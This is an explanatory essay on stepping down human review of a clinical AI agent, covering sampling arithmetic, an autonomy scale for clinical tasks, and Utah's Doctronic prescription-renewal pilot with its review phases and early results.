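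As in the silent trial, a changed agent has to start a new record. The plan should apply the same rule when the agent reads another agent's output and that other agent changes. The ward can first run the new version on stored cases to see how many proposals differ. If a reworded instruction changes three proposals in 1,000, a pharmacist can read all three, and a few weeks of full review may be enough. If a new model changes 200 in 1,000, the ward should repeat the silent trial. A full restart after every corrected typo would be stricter, but staff might then stop reporting small changes.

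### What sampling gives up

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 outputs a week, 1% of them are seriously wrong, and reviewers have a catch rate of 0.40. Full review then corrects four of the ten serious errors. If reviewers see a random 10% of outputs, they correct on average

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.4

errors a week, and the other 9.6 reach patients. A random sample therefore does little to protect individual patients. Its use is to show whether the agent is getting worse.

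Reviewing a sample of outputs can detect a rise in the error rate fairly well. Suppose the ward raises an alarm when reviewers catch five or more serious errors in four weeks. With a 1% error rate, they would catch 1.6 on average, and about one four-week period in forty would produce a false alarm. If the error rate rose to 5%, they would catch about eight, and the chance of an alarm within four weeks would be 90%. Over those four weeks, the agent would make around 200 serious errors, of which reviewers would correct about eight.

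Choosing outputs by risk protects more people than choosing them at random, for the same number of reviews. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 outputs are high-risk and contain six of the ten serious errors. Reviewing all 150 and a random 85 of the rest corrects about 2.6 errors a week, while reviewing 235 outputs chosen purely at random would correct 0.9. The random sample of the rest is still necessary, because the people who define "high-risk" may have overlooked a kind of error. For example, nobody on the ward would have thought to list scanned documents as high-risk before the dispute over the cardiologist's letter.

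### Where the stages fall on an autonomy scale

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy, A0 to A4. It assigns a level to a particular task and action within a workflow, not to a whole product. The examples below apply these levels to the ward.

| Level | Example on the ward | Stage of release |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The agent lists a patient's drugs and recent blood pressures | None needed |
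| A1, advisory decision support | It proposes stopping a drug, and the physician writes any order herself | Every output |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and the physician releases it | Every output |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The order takes effect without anyone authorising that case | Low-risk proposals outside the sample, and later all but the exceptions |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | It manages a patient's drugs over time and adapts its own approach | Outside this plan |

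The largest change comes when the first unreviewed order takes effect. Liu and Liu call this the delegation boundary, which falls between A2 and A3. Going from reviewing a 10% sample to reviewing only exceptions further reduces the review work, but it doesn't change the agent's authority over an unreviewed case.

Their definition of A2 also requires the authorisation to be informed and specific to the case. If physicians sign orders without reading them, the agent is only nominally at A2, and the hospital has skipped the conditions for the second stage.

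Liu and Liu treat more autonomy as optional and accept that a task may stay at A1 or A2 permanently. They also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an agent's authority when the conditions for it are not met. Their article is a viewpoint, and they leave several questions to later evaluation, including whether different assessors would assign the same task the same level.

### Utah's prescription renewals

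In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as the first state-approved programme in the US to give an AI system a legal role in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

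Press reports differ from the state's documents on how long physicians check every renewal. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which cites Politico, they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets the number at 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reads it the same way. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients in total and about 190 drugs, physicians would review an average of little more than one patient per drug,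 and they may never see a renewal of some drugs before the system issues them alone.

The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to a physician.

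On Liu and Liu's scale, the pilot would move from A2 to A3 at the start of phase two, even though physicians would still review every case. A physician can correct a 90-day prescription for a blood-pressure drug in a later review, but the patient may have been taking the drug for days by then. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, which would be far less review than the agreement requires.

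Reaching a set number of patients is a poor condition for moving to the next phase. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, adds that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two. But the agreement lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, without setting a passing level. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the calculation used for silent trials.

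Later agreements in Utah are more specific. One, with the company Legion, covers psychiatric drugs and includes numerical conditions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports on another, in which a system from the company Nolla prescribes acne creams and gels.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Later sampling |
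|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion, psychiatric maintenance drugs | 250 requests, over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Random, monthly |
| Nolla, eight acne treatments | 100 patients | 400 patients, checked weekly | At least 10% a month |

### What the first results show

Utah released five months of Doctronic results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

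A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This way of counting can only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the first physician's approvals again. If the state had required both physicians to approve, the rate could not have exceeded 91%.

The physicians worked for Doctronic, the number of cases was small, and they judged each renewal only on the information that the system had collected. Relying on that information would be a problem even for independent reviewers. If a patient's cardiologist had stopped a drug the week before and the note never reached Surescripts, the system and both physicians could wrongly agree to renew it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office contrasts Surescripts, a "fill record", with a full health record, which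 it calls a clinical narrative. It recommends that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that Doctronic record the reason if they decline both.

Requiring 98% agreement is also odd because physicians may not agree with each other that often. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians differ on one renewal in ten, a system can hardly match either of them 98% of the time. Yet a reviewer who signs everything produces 100% agreement. Physicians may disagree less about Legion's drugs, which are a narrower group. Still, a hospital that copies this condition should first plant errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. Otherwise, it may reduce review because its reviewers were inattentive.

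Good results can also lead a company to change its agent. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, given how many referrals the physicians found too cautious. Those referrals were about 9% of all requests. Physicians thought the referrals were appropriate for about another 19% of requests, and a tuned system might start approving some of those too. The agreement doesn't require a changed system to return to phase one, although the Office can alter or end the pilot at any time. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

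The Office did tighten the rules for risky drugs. In its memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, from the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any renewal with a "yes" answer would go to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

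After three months, the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. A physician had authorised every renewal, so this is evidence about the system when a physician reviews its outputs. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it. The published results include no renewals that took effect without prior review.

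### What contests add to monitoring

When reviewers no longer see most outputs, the nurses who hand out the tablets, the pharmacists who dispense them and the patients who take them can still contest the agent's decisions. Their objections then make up more of what the hospital knows about the agent. Under Utah's agreement, pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. In phase two, Doctronic has to report how often each happens.

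A rising objection rate doesn't identify what is wrong. The logged grounds for objecting narrow it down, and free-text comments can reveal problems that aren't on the menu. "See letter" and "cardiology already tried this" may both be filed under "other", but a person who reads 50 such comments in a sitting will notice what they have in common. A language model could sort a larger number, but someone should read a sample from each group to check the sorting.

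The ward should also compare contest rates between patient groups. Suppose staff contest 24 of 200 proposals (12%) for patients with scanned histories and 32 of 800 (4%) for everyone else. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. An adjudicator's findings then show whether the agent does worse for the first group or staff merely distrust it more there. A low rate should also be checked, since patients who don't speak the staff's language may raise few contests because nobody has asked them.

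Counts of contests and overrides are hard to compare across stages. If review falls from all outputs to a fifth, overrides will fall by about 80% even if the agent has not improved. A manager who mistakes the drop for improvement might approve even less review. Overrides per reviewed output are a better measure, provided the ward keeps high-risk cases separate from the random sample.

Published work offers few examples to copy. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a physician summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The summary's title overstates this finding, because a study may end before anyone uses the system, and a hospital may monitor a system without publishing how. Even so, a hospital writing a procedure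 for this oversight will have to design most of it alone.

### How much review to give up

Workload is the most obvious reason to review less. Mello notes that US physicians aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. The Office adds that physicians covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. If so, the alternative to Doctronic's system is often a quick approval by a physician. But the Office also concedes that a patient's longer history matters most in chronic illness, which weakens its comparison with prescriptions from emergency departments.

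On the ward, the 235 reviews in the second stage take about eight hours a week and correct 2.6 serious errors. Full review takes 25 more hours a week and corrects 1.4 more serious errors. At a false override rate of 1%, full review would also wrongly override about ten correct proposals a week, compared with about two in the second stage. The pharmacist might prevent more harm by spending those 25 hours with patients for whom the agent proposed nothing.

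Reviewing fewer outputs can also help a reviewer pay attention, because she has more time for each case and encounters errors more often. If her catch rate rose from 0.40 to about 0.63, the second stage would correct as many errors as full review. Nobody has shown that it would rise this far, but the ward can test this with planted errors before committing to fewer reviews. The opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents* (2026) argues for a similar use of clinicians' attention. An agent would prepare low-risk, routine work for them to review, and the software would deliberately slow them down at high-risk steps.

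In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), an article about radiology, Rajpurkar and Topol go further and suggest separating the roles of physicians and AI, because physicians who work with AI often do no better than the AI alone. The AI may prepare a case before the radiologist interprets it, or write the report afterwards, or the department may divide the cases so that the AI handles some alone. Dividing the cases would remove automation bias and false overrides from the cases the AI handles alone. However, it is difficult to decide which cases are simple before anyone has looked at them. For example, an old man with two falls and low blood pressure on standing at first looked like a simple case for stopping a beta-blocker.

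Reviewers may also lose some of their skill if they practise less. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that physicians performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI to help find polyps and some after. The share in which physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

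This drop is worrying, but the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and other things at the centres may have changed over the same months. It included only 19 endoscopists, all experienced, so it can't show what happens to trainees. They also used AI as a live aid, which is a different task from checking finished proposals. The result is therefore a reason for caution on the ward, but weak evidence of what will happen there. A pharmacist who sees only exceptions will seldom do an ordinary medication review, so the hospital could have her complete a few each week without the agent. These would keep her in practice and show whether her accuracy is slipping.

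Rare harms are the strongest argument for keeping full review of some outputs. An error that occurs once in 5,000 proposals may never appear in a weekly sample of 85, and if it can kill, the ward cannot acceptably wait to learn about it from experience. Review also gives someone a chance to reconsider a treatment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the pilot, warned that patients who refill drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A renewal can match the old prescription exactly and still be a missed chance to change it. State officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which is a convincing reason only for phase one.

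The quality of the evidence also matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the only publication on Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists that had no independent review. The paper compared diagnoses in 500 telehealth consultations, and a match on diagnosis is weak evidence about renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. A silent trial could have provided that data. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October the state announced a network of outside evaluators for its pilots.

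Accountability is harder to assign when nobody has looked at the case. Utah's agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, but the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Office proposed deleting that clause. Without the clause, an injured patient has a clearer claim against the company, but the named prescriber may still never have seen the prescription. A hospital can avoid this problem by recording who approved letting each type of output take effect without review, and on what evidence. That person is accountable for errors in those outputs, so she also needs the power to restore full review.
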